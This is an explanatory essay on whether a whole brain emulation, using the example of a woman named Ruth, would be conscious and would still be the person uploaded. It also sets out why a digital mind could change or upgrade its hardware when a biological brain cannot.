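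According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, whether a machine is conscious depends on its physical causal structure. The theory's proponents start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much causal structure a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. If signals run only one way through a system, with no loops, its Φ is zero.

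*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that produce the same outputs and step through equivalent sequences of internal states. The units of the first form a single whole with a rich causal structure. Three units of the second also form a whole, but with much lower integrated information (Φ = 3.64). The third splits into two smaller systems. According to the theory, the three networks would therefore differ in what they experience. They match state for state, as Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation requires, so if the theory is right, even a perfect emulation could lack the original's experiences.

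In an ordinary computer, Ruth's model neurons are numbers in memory. A processor fetches some of them, does arithmetic and writes the results back, so one model neuron never acts directly on another. The layout of the processor and memory determines which parts act on which, and that layout is the same whether the machine is running Ruth or a spreadsheet. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), such a computer would probably break down into many small parts rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it ran. *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

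The objection doesn't apply to all silicon hardware. Neuromorphic chips are laid out like neural circuits, with physical elements in place of neurons and physical connections in place of synapses. The elements physically act on one another, and loops in the brain become loops in the hardware. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites Tononi's view that a neuromorphic computer could be conscious for this reason. But even a chip labeled neuromorphic would lose much of this resemblance if its designers saved space by using one circuit to simulate hundreds of neurons in turn.

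The theory's defenders can therefore agree with Chalmers about a brain rebuilt from suitable chips but disagree about one run as a program. They would expect experience to shrink or break up as an ordinary computer took over from the patient's neurons, though they accept that the patient would report nothing unusual. They would have to accept something similar for uploads. If Ruth's operator moved her from a neuromorphic machine to a conventional server while she was speaking, she would finish her sentence even though her experiences might have almost stopped partway through.

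The theory's main weakness is its limited evidence. Researchers can compare its predictions with what people report when they are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic. But no report could show that two systems with identical behaviour differ in experience, so the theory's conclusion about computers rests almost entirely on its starting assumptions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) records that Chalmers has publicly asked the theory's defenders to explain why conventional computers can't be conscious.

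### Biological naturalism

Others think consciousness requires life. Biological naturalism, as *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes it, implies that computer chips will never give rise to consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of its best-known recent defenders, connects consciousness with the processes by which bodies keep themselves alive.

One version concerns scale. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also summarises 2026 work by Milinkovic and Aru, who argue that everything in a brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, is so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the whole computation. They therefore reject the scale separation that emulation needs. If they are right, a model that left out the fine detail should eventually behave wrongly, so their claim is partly testable. But it gives less reason to doubt an emulation that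 included the detail and behaved correctly.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger made a broader criticism in a lecture in Vienna in February 2026, which he published as *The Cyborg Myth* and *The myth of mind uploading*. He argues that believers in uploading describe the mind as an abstract pattern, then mistake that pattern for the mind itself and assume it could be removed from the body.

Jaeger compares the replacement argument to the Ship of Theseus, whose rotting planks the Athenians replaced one by one. A plank has a fixed shape and a fixed job, so a new plank can do what the old one did. But a neuron grows, responds to hormones and to cells that aren't neurons, and behaves differently depending on its history. Jaeger doubts that anyone could list everything a neuron does, or therefore know that a chip does all of it. Surgeons would also have to make each swap while the brain was running,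 and he thinks the mind might be lost at one particular swap.

Jaeger also argues that cells make themselves. Enzymes help build chains of amino acids, the chains fold into working proteins in the fluid inside the cell, and some of those proteins sit in the membrane and keep the fluid in the right condition for folding. Each process depends on the others. A computer's hardware comes from a factory, and its software can't rebuild it. Jaeger concludes that no program can capture everything a living thing might do, and that sentience needs a material that can make itself. He allows that this material could be an alien chemistry quite unlike human tissue.

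Most of this bears on whether anyone could build a faithful emulation, not on whether it would be conscious. Chalmers's chips handle chemical signals as well as spikes, and he would replace non-neural cells and parts of cells if they mattered. An emulation also doesn't have to capture every possible future of every cell if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

The point about self-making concerns consciousness directly, but Jaeger gives little reason to think experience depends on it. Neurons take days or weeks to replace most of their proteins, while a person can see a flash of red in a fraction of a second. Jaeger would need to explain what the slow rebuilding contributes to seeing the flash. He challenges his opponents to carry out the swaps and prove him wrong. The experiment could show whether a patient's abilities survived, but Chalmers concedes that the patient would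 report unchanged experience whether or not it had changed.

Some researchers emphasise the whole body. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts," but her colleague Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Emulation researchers plan to give their models a real or virtual body. That might satisfy someone who thinks a mind needs to sense and act, but not someone who thinks it needs a living body.

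Introspection can't decide between these views. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between the "meat" that carries out a mental process and the role the process plays. People can tell by introspection that they are having an experience, but not which of the two it depends on. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* suggests using biological naturalism as a guide to which kinds of processing matter, rather than as a conclusive case against conscious computers. On that reading, if metabolism turned out to be important, researchers could ask what it does for the brain and whether a machine could do the same.

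### Why an upload's word counts for little

People usually judge whether someone is in pain partly by asking. With an upload, the answer carries almost no information. Ruth says she is conscious, so a faithful emulation of Ruth will say so too, because it reproduces whatever led her to say it. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs makes this exact:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | conscious) ÷ P(report | not conscious)

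A faithful emulation would almost certainly say it was conscious whether or not it was, so its saying so leaves the odds the same. Someone who was 60% confident that the upload was conscious should still be 60% confident after an hour of moving conversation. If the upload denied being conscious, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the scan or the model, since Ruth, the person scanned, would not have denied it.

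A language model's claims to be conscious are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. The model learned from text by people who say they are conscious. An upload's claims would come from a working copy of the processes that produce Ruth's own claims. A functionalist can take that copying as a good reason to believe the upload is conscious, but the reason would hold even if the upload had said nothing.

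Other measurements don't avoid the difficulty. Lienkaemper says that nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to justify trusting a measurement, and that a theory confirmed in human brains might not hold for machines. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still behave normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He may be right about what people would believe, but their belief would rest on behaviour that both sides predict.

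### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", a term it uses only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. The median was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models.

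The sample was small and far from random. It included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them largely through research groups and professional networks, and most had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. In a 2020 survey they cite, only about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though it was still the most popular view.

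The public may be harder to persuade. Caviola and Saad describe a study in which Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine that all relevant experts were certain that some humanlike systems, including whole brain emulations, were conscious. Most participants still doubted that the systems would have much subjective experience.

When asking about timing, Caviola and Saad counted only systems that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median for 2040 varied with background, from about 50% among the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists to 35% among the academics and 15% among the seven forecasters.

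Few respondents expected the first conscious computer system to be a brain emulation. Their median probabilities were 50% for machine learning, 15% for brain simulation, and 20% for nobody ever creating a conscious system. In their comments, they mentioned the difficulty of brain scanning, the disappointing record of large brain-simulation projects, and the much greater investment in machine learning.

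## Would the person who uploads survive?

Even if Ruth's upload is conscious, it might be somebody else. If technicians have to destroy her brain to scan it, Ruth needs to know beforehand whether she will wake up in the computer, or whether she will die and someone with her memories will wake up there.

Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, as two new copies of a novel are. They are numerically identical if they are one and the same thing, as Ruth and the owner of Ruth's house are. Chalmers illustrates the difference by imagining a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same functional organisation and conscious states as him. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even if the neuron-replacement argument succeeds, it can't settle whether Ruth survives.

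### Five accounts of survival

According to biological accounts, a person is a living organism, or a living brain, and lasts only as long as it stays alive. On these accounts, Ruth could survive losing all her memories but not being turned into software. The philosopher Eric Olson, who defends a view of this kind, compares uploading to resurrection. Believers in resurrection have to explain how someone who perished completely in the grave can exist in the next world with her mind intact, and he thinks believers in uploading have to explain how she can exist that way in a computer.

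Psychological accounts go back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who tied being the same person to consciousness of one's own past. Later versions, by Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit among others, require an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits in which each link helps to cause the next. At sixty, Ruth may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back. Defenders disagree about which causes count. An upload made from a good scan qualifies if any reliable process will do, but not if the cause must be the normal workings of a living brain.

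Under Robert Nozick's theory, Ruth is whichever later candidate continues her most closely, if it is close enough and no rival ties with it. Michael Cerullo's 2015 theory of branching identity is more permissive and holds that a person continues in every branch that preserves her psychological structure. Parfit went further and argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. He thought people have reason to care about psychological continuity itself, which he called relation R and which can hold between people who are not numerically identical.

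If the upload is conscious and accurate, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Scan that leaves the brain intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ruth dies | Ruth dies once too little living tissue is left | Ruth is the woman with the brain |
| Psychological (any reliable cause, no branching) | Ruth is the upload | Ruth is the upload | Neither is Ruth |
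| Closest continuer | Ruth is the upload | Ruth is the upload | Ruth is the woman with the brain |
| Branching identity | Ruth continues as the upload | Ruth continues as the upload | Ruth continues as both |
| Parfit's relation R | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

### One scan, three Ruths

In one thought experiment, Ruth lies down in a scanner that doesn't harm the brain. An hour later, three people remember doing so. One is the woman who climbs out, and the others are Upload A and Upload B, which start from the same scan on separate computers. By lunchtime, the woman is eating soup, Upload A is reading a contract and Upload B is arguing with the operator.

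Numerical identity is symmetric and transitive: if *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*, and if *b* is also *c*, then *a* is *c*. Let *R* be Ruth before the scan, *W* the woman afterwards, and *A* and *B* the uploads. If all three are Ruth, then

*W* = *R*, *A* = *R* and *B* = *R*, so *W* = *A* = *B*

But the woman knows how the soup tastes and Upload A doesn't, and one person can't both know something and not know it. So at most one of the three is Ruth. Upload A and Upload B started from the same file, so it can hardly be one of them rather than the other. Either the woman is Ruth or none of them is.

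Biological theorists say the woman is Ruth, because her brain never stopped living. They consider the uploads new people who seem to remember someone else's life. On this view, a destructive scan would kill Ruth.

Psychological theorists have more trouble, because all three are psychologically continuous with Ruth. They can add a rule that continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. Under that rule, Ruth ceased to exist on Monday, although the woman felt nothing unusual and went home to Ruth's house. Or they can require that a living brain cause the continuity, which makes the woman Ruth but also makes destructive uploading fatal again.

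Nozick's account also implies that the woman is Ruth, but only while she is alive. If she dies in the scanner, Upload A and Upload B have equal claims to be Ruth, so neither is. But if the technicians never start Upload B, Upload A is Ruth. Her survival would depend on whether somebody switched on a computer that has no effect on her. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable.

Other philosophers count people differently. David Lewis suggested that when a person branches, several people were sharing one body all along. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects this "multiple occupancy" and instead distinguishes types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If Ruth is a type, the woman and the uploads can all be tokens of her without being the same token. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only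 if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, in which case Ruth could have many instances. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that uploading loses the token but thinks that saving the type may be worth it. That might satisfy Ruth if she mainly wants her character and projects to continue, but it offers less comfort if she is afraid of dying, because the person in the scanner is a token.

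Cerullo would say that Ruth continues as all three, though they are separate people from then on. "Continues as" then can't mean "is numerically identical to", because identity is transitive and the three would have to be identical to one another. It is hard to see what the phrase adds to Parfit's relation R.

Parfit reached his view through a thought experiment about brain surgery. People can live with only one working hemisphere. Suppose surgeons moved one of Ruth's hemispheres to a new body and the other hemisphere died. Most people who accept a psychological account would say she had survived. If surgeons instead successfully moved each hemisphere to a different body, the two patients couldn't both be Ruth, for the reason just given. But a second successful transplant can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. So Ruth would keep what matters even if, strictly speaking, neither patient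 was Ruth. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies the same reasoning to uploading, where the resulting person may have no organic body.

Of these answers, Parfit's requires the fewest awkward additions, but it leaves a practical problem. If all three stand in the same relation to Ruth, they seem to have equal claims to her house and her friends. Chalmers observes that most people would naturally give those to the biological original.

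### Two arguments that can't both be right

Chalmers sets out an argument for pessimism about destructive uploading and another for optimism, using himself, "Dave", as the patient. The pessimistic argument starts from the harmless scanner:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the upload isn't Dave.
2. If the upload isn't Dave in that case, it isn't Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
3. So after a destructive scan, the upload isn't Dave.

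The second premise is plausible because the upload is the same in both cases. The only difference is whether a brain still exists somewhere else.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month. After a month he is surely still Dave, and the same holds for each later month. By transitivity, the wholly artificial system after 100 months is Dave too. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the replacements killed him. Chalmers then makes the replacements smaller, until the sceptic has to claim that losing a single neuron can kill a person, although neurons die in healthy brains all the time.

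Next he speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. Dave can stay awake throughout, with a single continuous stream of consciousness. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading. It is hard to say why Dave would survive the slower replacements but not this one.

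A sceptic can reply that survival comes in degrees. Dave largely survives as the person he is next month, but less so with each later month, so the treatment kills him slowly. Chalmers answers that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might then be killing everyone slowly. He thinks pessimists do better to argue that the intermediate stages matter. If a ship's owners replace its planks over several days, it is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He thinks the optimist's best reply to the other argument is Parfit's, that after a harmless scan Dave survives as both the man and the upload, even if he isn't identical to either.

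Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He would happily choose gradual uploading if his biological brain were falling behind. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene think this preference is a mistake. They argue that building an upload from a scan is equivalent to replacing the whole brain instantly, which is equivalent to replacing it gradually, so either every method preserves the person or none does. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* replies that the methods differ in immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier state directly produces its later state. During gradual replacement, the working brain produces its own next state at every step, whereas during a scan it produces a file that technicians use to build something else.

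If that reply is right, gradual uploading protects Ruth only until she first changes computers, because an operator would move her by copying a file and starting it on the new machine. Anyone who thinks that people can't survive being transferred as a file should think that this move would kill Ruth, even if she had been uploaded neuron by neuron.

Another proposal is meant to keep consciousness continuous without replacing neurons one at a time. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe would connect a biological hemisphere to an artificial one through an artificial version of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If consciousness merged across the link, the artificial hemisphere might later be able to run alone. That would avoid the gap left by a scan after death, but the link would have to do what the natural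 fibres seem to do, and nobody has built one.

### A case against every route

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider see good reason for pessimism about whether a person would survive either instant or gradual uploading. Ordinary objects move between places along a continuous path. If technicians scan Ruth in London and start the upload in Leeds, only information follows such a path from her skull to the computer, and information about Ruth's brain is not Ruth. Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading raises the same issues, so spreading the process over months wouldn't help her survive.

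IEET's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, an article from a technology-ethics think tank, examines this demand for spatial continuity and the related idea that a person depends on uninterrupted neural firing. The demand for uninterrupted firing is too strict, because in some heart operations surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients who recover still have their memories and personalities.

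The objection from spatial continuity is harder to dismiss, because the patient's brain stays in place throughout such an operation. But it counts more heavily against scanning than against gradual replacement. If the chips sit in Ruth's head and work alongside her remaining neurons, a continuous path connects her old brain to her new one. Corabi and Schneider would need to explain why chips can't replace cells the way new molecules replace old ones. The path is less clear in the version of gradual uploading where the devices send their work by radio to a computer outside the skull.

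### Is refusing the safer bet?

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that Ruth can decide without first settling whether computers can think. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager about God and John Searle's view that computers can't think. If Ruth refuses to upload, she lives and can still have enhancements that leave her brain intact. If she uploads, she lives longer and thinks faster if Searle is wrong, but dies if he is right. Agar holds that even a 20% doubt that computers can think is enough to make uploading irrational.

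Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide anyone's choices, because too many ordinary actions would break it. He also thinks the risk is probably lower than Agar recognises. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar later conceded that the size of the risk matters. A simple formula shows how much. Let *p* be Ruth's chance of dying if she uploads, *V* the value to her of life as an upload, and *L* the value of the life she would otherwise have, with death at zero. If she wants the highest expected value, she should upload only if

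(1 − *p*) × *V* > *L*

At Agar's 20% risk, uploading makes sense only if life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times the alternative. The wager was about consciousness, but doubts about identity add to the risk. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that the upload would be conscious, and thinks a conscious upload has a 50% chance of being her. By her estimate, she has a 40% chance of surviving, so life as an upload has to be worth more than 2.5 times the alternative.

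Agar doubts that uploading would be worth so much more. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both have an expected value of $100,000, because the first million satisfies most of their wants. He expects medicine to offer very long, healthy lives before anyone can upload, so a candidate would already have most of what she wanted. He also worries that a vastly more intelligent Ruth might stop caring about her children, a prospect that would horrify her now. Levy answers that people who already have many enhancements may value further gains more than people today can imagine.

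Agar defends the size of the risk by appealing to modesty about philosophy. He argues that informed people with no ulterior motive disagree about whether computers can think, so Ruth should take seriously the possibility that she is wrong. He asks whether a philosopher who is confident that everything is physical would stake her life on it for a small sum of money. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* objects that this only restates the original wager in a more general form.

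Agar allows an exception for the dying. If Ruth had one year left and her upload could expect twenty equally good years, uploading would be the better choice under the formula unless her risk of not surviving it was above 95%. The wager gives healthy people a good reason to wait, but it gives someone who would otherwise die soon little reason to refuse.

### Restoring an old snapshot

Suppose an operator deletes the uploaded Ruth and restores her from a week-old snapshot. If the restored Ruth learns about the missing week, she may think of it as amnesia.

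Amnesia is an inexact comparison because a patient who loses a week of memories to a blow to the head still has the brain that lived through that week, perhaps with habits or moods from those days. Nothing from Ruth's lost week reaches the restored Ruth. The deleted Ruth and the restored Ruth are two branches from the same snapshot, like Upload A and Upload B, except that they run one after the other.

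Parfit discussed a similar case involving sleeping pills. Some pills leave a person awake for an hour, but the next day she remembers only the first half of it. During the second half-hour she is on a short branch that ends when she falls asleep, yet people take such pills without believing they are about to die. If they are right, losing a week is a larger loss of the same kind. At fifty, Ruth would lose about one part in 2,600 of her life. If the snapshot were ten years old, she might lose a marriage and a child, and the restored Ruth would resemble the deleted one much less. On Parfit's view, the loss grows with the age of the snapshot, and there is no particular point at which it turns from amnesia into death.

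Views that depend on numerical identity give an odder result. The deleted and restored Ruths never exist at the same time, so we can consistently call them one person who lost a week. But if the operator starts the snapshot a minute before the deletion, two Ruths with different thoughts exist at once, and they can't be the same person. Whether Ruth forgot a week or died would then depend on a minute's overlap, which is hard to believe. Either the deletion was a death in both cases or, as Parfit's view suggests, identity is the wrong thing to ask about.

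Supporters of emulation disagree about this too. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that some, including Cerullo, think every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating one would be a death. Others, such as the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, think identity consists mainly in memories, so it might sometimes be acceptable to create and delete branches as long as the memories persist. Even on Hayworth's view, the operator has destroyed a week of Ruth's memories that exist nowhere else.

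Chalmers thinks a long delay between the scan and the start of the upload won't change most people's view of whether the person survives. Those who think a person can survive a destructive scan can compare the delay to a long coma, while those who think the scan kills the person will say the upload is at best a copy, however soon it starts.

### What people believe

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity, 17% favoured a biological one, and 12% thought identity was a further fact beyond body and psychology. The survey also asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Overall, 38% called this survival and 31% death. The answers largely followed people's theories of identity. Among those with a psychological view, 67% chose survival, compared with 12%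 of those with a biological view. A later survey, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, found 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. Chalmers expects biological theorists to be even more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, since uploading also replaces the living material.

People who work on preserving brains are more optimistic. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners of biostasis (the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later) whether an ideal whole brain emulation would count as revival and allow experience to continue. Sixteen of the 22 respondents (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure.

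The researchers invited 46 people from their own professional networks and a biostasis conference. Fewer than half replied, so each answer moved the result by more than four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose this field are probably more hopeful about it than other scientists. Even in an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, the low-temperature form of biostasis, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

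As with consciousness, asking the uploads wouldn't settle the question. One practitioner pointed out that an enthusiast's emulation would still be enthusiastic about uploading, while a doubter's might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation.

Psychologists have studied whether people approve of uploading, which is different from asking whether they think anyone would survive it. In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported four studies with 952 participants in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* Participants read about a scientist uploading his mind. Those who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned him more, while science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved more. The researchers varied whether the scientist's body died and whether his mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or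 a chimpanzee, but neither detail explained the results.

A second study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), included 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved slightly less. These were exploratory correlations, so they don't show that belief in an afterlife causes disapproval. Participants were also judging a story in which the scientist survives, uploading by gradual replacement and waking up inside the computer.

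If uploading became common, public opinion might matter in another way. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construct, so an upload would also need other people to keep treating it as the person who had uploaded. They compare this with the Dalai Lama, whose identity Tibetan Buddhists recognise from one body to the next. Such recognition could decide whether Ruth's upload keeps her name and clients, but it couldn't help Ruth work out, before a destructive scan, whether she should expect to wake up.

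## Why can a digital mind upgrade its hardware when a brain cannot?

When the operator of Ruth's computer buys a better one, he can move her to it with her memories and skills intact. If the new machine runs the same model twice as fast, Ruth thinks twice as fast. No surgeon could have moved the living Ruth into a better brain, even if one had been available.

### Why a program can change machines

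Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, places the boundary between software and hardware at the instruction set, which defines every operation a processor can carry out. A program specifies which of these operations to perform, in what order, and how to use the results. The same program runs on any two processors that implement the same instruction set, even if they differ in size, speed and internal design. The program's state at any moment is a set of numbers in memory, so one computer can read all of it out and another can load it exactly.

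Early computers did not separate the program from the machine. Hooker writes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that their makers built them for single uses. Charles Babbage, for example, intended his difference machine only to compute polynomials. Hooker observes that human intelligence is also both algorithm and machine, and that nobody has more than one brain in a lifetime.

In a tax lawyer's brain, the synapses that store her knowledge of tax law also carry out the computation when she applies it. To move that knowledge to a better brain, surgeons would have to measure the strength of every synapse and then set matching synapses in the new brain, whose cells would not correspond one to one with hers. Surgeons cannot do this at present, so the only way to transfer a skill from one brain to another is to teach it.

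### What counts as a hardware advantage

Sotala defines the hardware advantage relative to the minimum computer that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. Sotala counts any hardware beyond that minimum as an advantage, because a digital mind's operators can keep adding more, while humans "cannot drastically upgrade their brains". The definition works even though nobody knows what the minimum is, but it leaves open whether a mind could make good use of the extra hardware.

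Hardware is the first of his four categories. The others are self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps, such as the habit of answering an easier question instead of a hard one.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more detailed list of five hardware and five software advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom rules out memory sharing for the first emulations, because minds can swap memories only if they store them in a standard format. The other entries in the last column are inferences from what an emulation copies.

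| Advantage | Kind | What a digital mind could have | Would an early upload have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Hardware | Parts that switch millions of times faster than neurons | Yes, if the computer can run the model faster than real time |
| Internal communication | Hardware | Signals at up to the speed of light | Only as part of a general speed-up |
| Number of elements | Hardware | A computer the size of a warehouse | Not until someone knows where to add neurons |
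| Storage | Hardware | Larger working and long-term memory | Better files, but the same working memory |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Hardware | Parts that don't tire, and millions of sensors | Partly; the model may still get tired |
| Editability | Software | Quick experiments with its own settings | Yes, with unpredictable results |
| Duplicability | Software | Exact copies | Yes |
| Goal coordination | Software | Many copies with one aim | At first, until the copies diverge |
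| Memory sharing | Software | New skills by swapping files | No |
| New modules and algorithms | Software | Built-in support for, say, engineering | No, not without redesigning part of the brain |

### Speed

Some work must be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before. A computer's serial power is how fast it completes such steps. Sotala suggests that a mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each second on the clock. Even a 10% lead would give it more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

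Bostrom gives the peak rate of a neuron as about 200 spikes per second, so anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Human neurons grown in a dish briefly exceeded that rate in *Long-term morphological and functional dynamics of human stem cell-derived neuronal networks*, reaching 588 spikes per second. Average rates are much lower. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives means of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, apparently from rodents. It also reports that in rodent grey matter, spikes use about 20% of the energy and their effects on the receiving cells about 50%, so faster firing would take much more energy.

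A processor running at two billion cycles per second is ten million times faster than a neuron operating at 200 cycles per second, the figure Bostrom uses. That ratio is a poor guide to how fast an upload could run, because a computer needs many operations to update one model neuron and each processor has to simulate many neurons.

Signals inside the brain are also slow. Bostrom uses an upper limit of 120 metres per second. If a signal had to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds at that speed, the brain could be at most 60 centimetres across. Its volume would be about 0.11 cubic metres, some 90 times that of a human brain. An electronic system the size of a dwarf planet could meet the same deadline.

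Most human nerve fibres are far below that limit. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, stimulated the brain surface of 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51 and timed the responses elsewhere. In adults, signals crossed the long-range connections at about 3 to 6 metres per second. A smaller study, *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, estimated about 13 metres per second, but distance explained less than 5% of the variation in its timings. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, measured 17 patients and found mostly slow connections with a few very fast ones, which may explain some of the spread in these results.

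At 6 metres per second, a signal can make a ten-millisecond round trip over only three centimetres, less than the width of a brain. On these measurements, most long connections would already exceed Bostrom's ten-millisecond limit, although his calculation suggests that brains could grow much larger before slow signals became a problem. Thicker fibres conduct faster, but only a few of them fit in a skull.

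An upload would still have these delays even with faster links. If a signal takes 25 milliseconds to travel between two regions of Ruth's brain, a faithful model includes the same delay in simulated time. Better hardware shortens the delay in real time only by running the whole model faster.

Operators might also run into a limit on speed. Recent computers have gained power mostly by adding processors that work in parallel, and Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show why this may not make a mind much faster:

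speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

If processors can do 99% of a program's work in parallel, a thousand of them make it about 91 times faster than one would, but a million make it only about 100 times faster. An emulated brain should be easy to divide among processors because its neurons work at the same time. The processors would still have to exchange spikes, which could slow them down.

### Size and energy

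Extra processors can handle a bigger problem even when they can't solve the original one faster. Sotala suggests that a mind with more parallel power might pursue several trains of thought at once, or weigh more considerations in a decision. His evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This is only suggestive, because animals with bigger brains also evolved the wiring to suit them. Brain size is also an imperfect guide to intelligence, since sperm whales have brains five times the size of a human's.

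A bigger brain also needs more food. The human brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* estimates its power at about 15 watts and reports that power rises roughly in line with the number of neurons. A brain with twice as many neurons would therefore need about 30 watts, or a third of the body's energy if the rest of the body used as much as before. Hard thinking often adds less than 5% to what a brain uses at rest, so resting saves little energy, whereas a paused upload needs only storage.

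The birth canal is a less certain limit on brain size. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. The traditional explanation is the "obstetrical dilemma": a pelvis wide enough for a bigger head would make walking upright less efficient. Another is that a pregnant woman can't supply enough energy to grow a larger brain before birth. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* found that some other primates have an even tighter fit between the newborn's head and the pelvis. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* suggests that wider pelves may have weakened the pelvic floor rather than hindered walking. The birth canal limits the head only at birth, and the brain more than triples in size afterward. The skull is a firmer limit for an adult because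 it has stopped growing.

A computer has no skull. Its owners can fill a warehouse with processors and connect it by cable to a second warehouse.

### Memory, repair and transport

People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory. Bostrom expects digital minds to hold more, which might let them grasp intuitively what humans have to work through step by step. He cites an estimate that human long-term memory holds about a billion bits, much less than a cheap smartphone stores. An upload's file would be far larger than that, because it would have to record the strength of every synapse and not only the facts the person remembers.

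Ruth's memories would also stay as unreliable as before, since a faithful emulation would recall her childhood the way she did. She could search a perfect record of every contract she had read since uploading, but a lawyer with a laptop could do the same. To remember the contracts directly, she would need changes to the model of her brain.

Brains tire after a few hours of work and, as Bostrom notes, begin to decay permanently after a few decades. Computer parts fail too, but the operator can replace them and load the latest saved copy of the mind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2025 talk that a digital neural network can survive the destruction of its hardware if someone has stored its connection strengths, according to the University of Bristol's summary, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. An upload would also need a record of the rest of its state and a computer that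 could run it.

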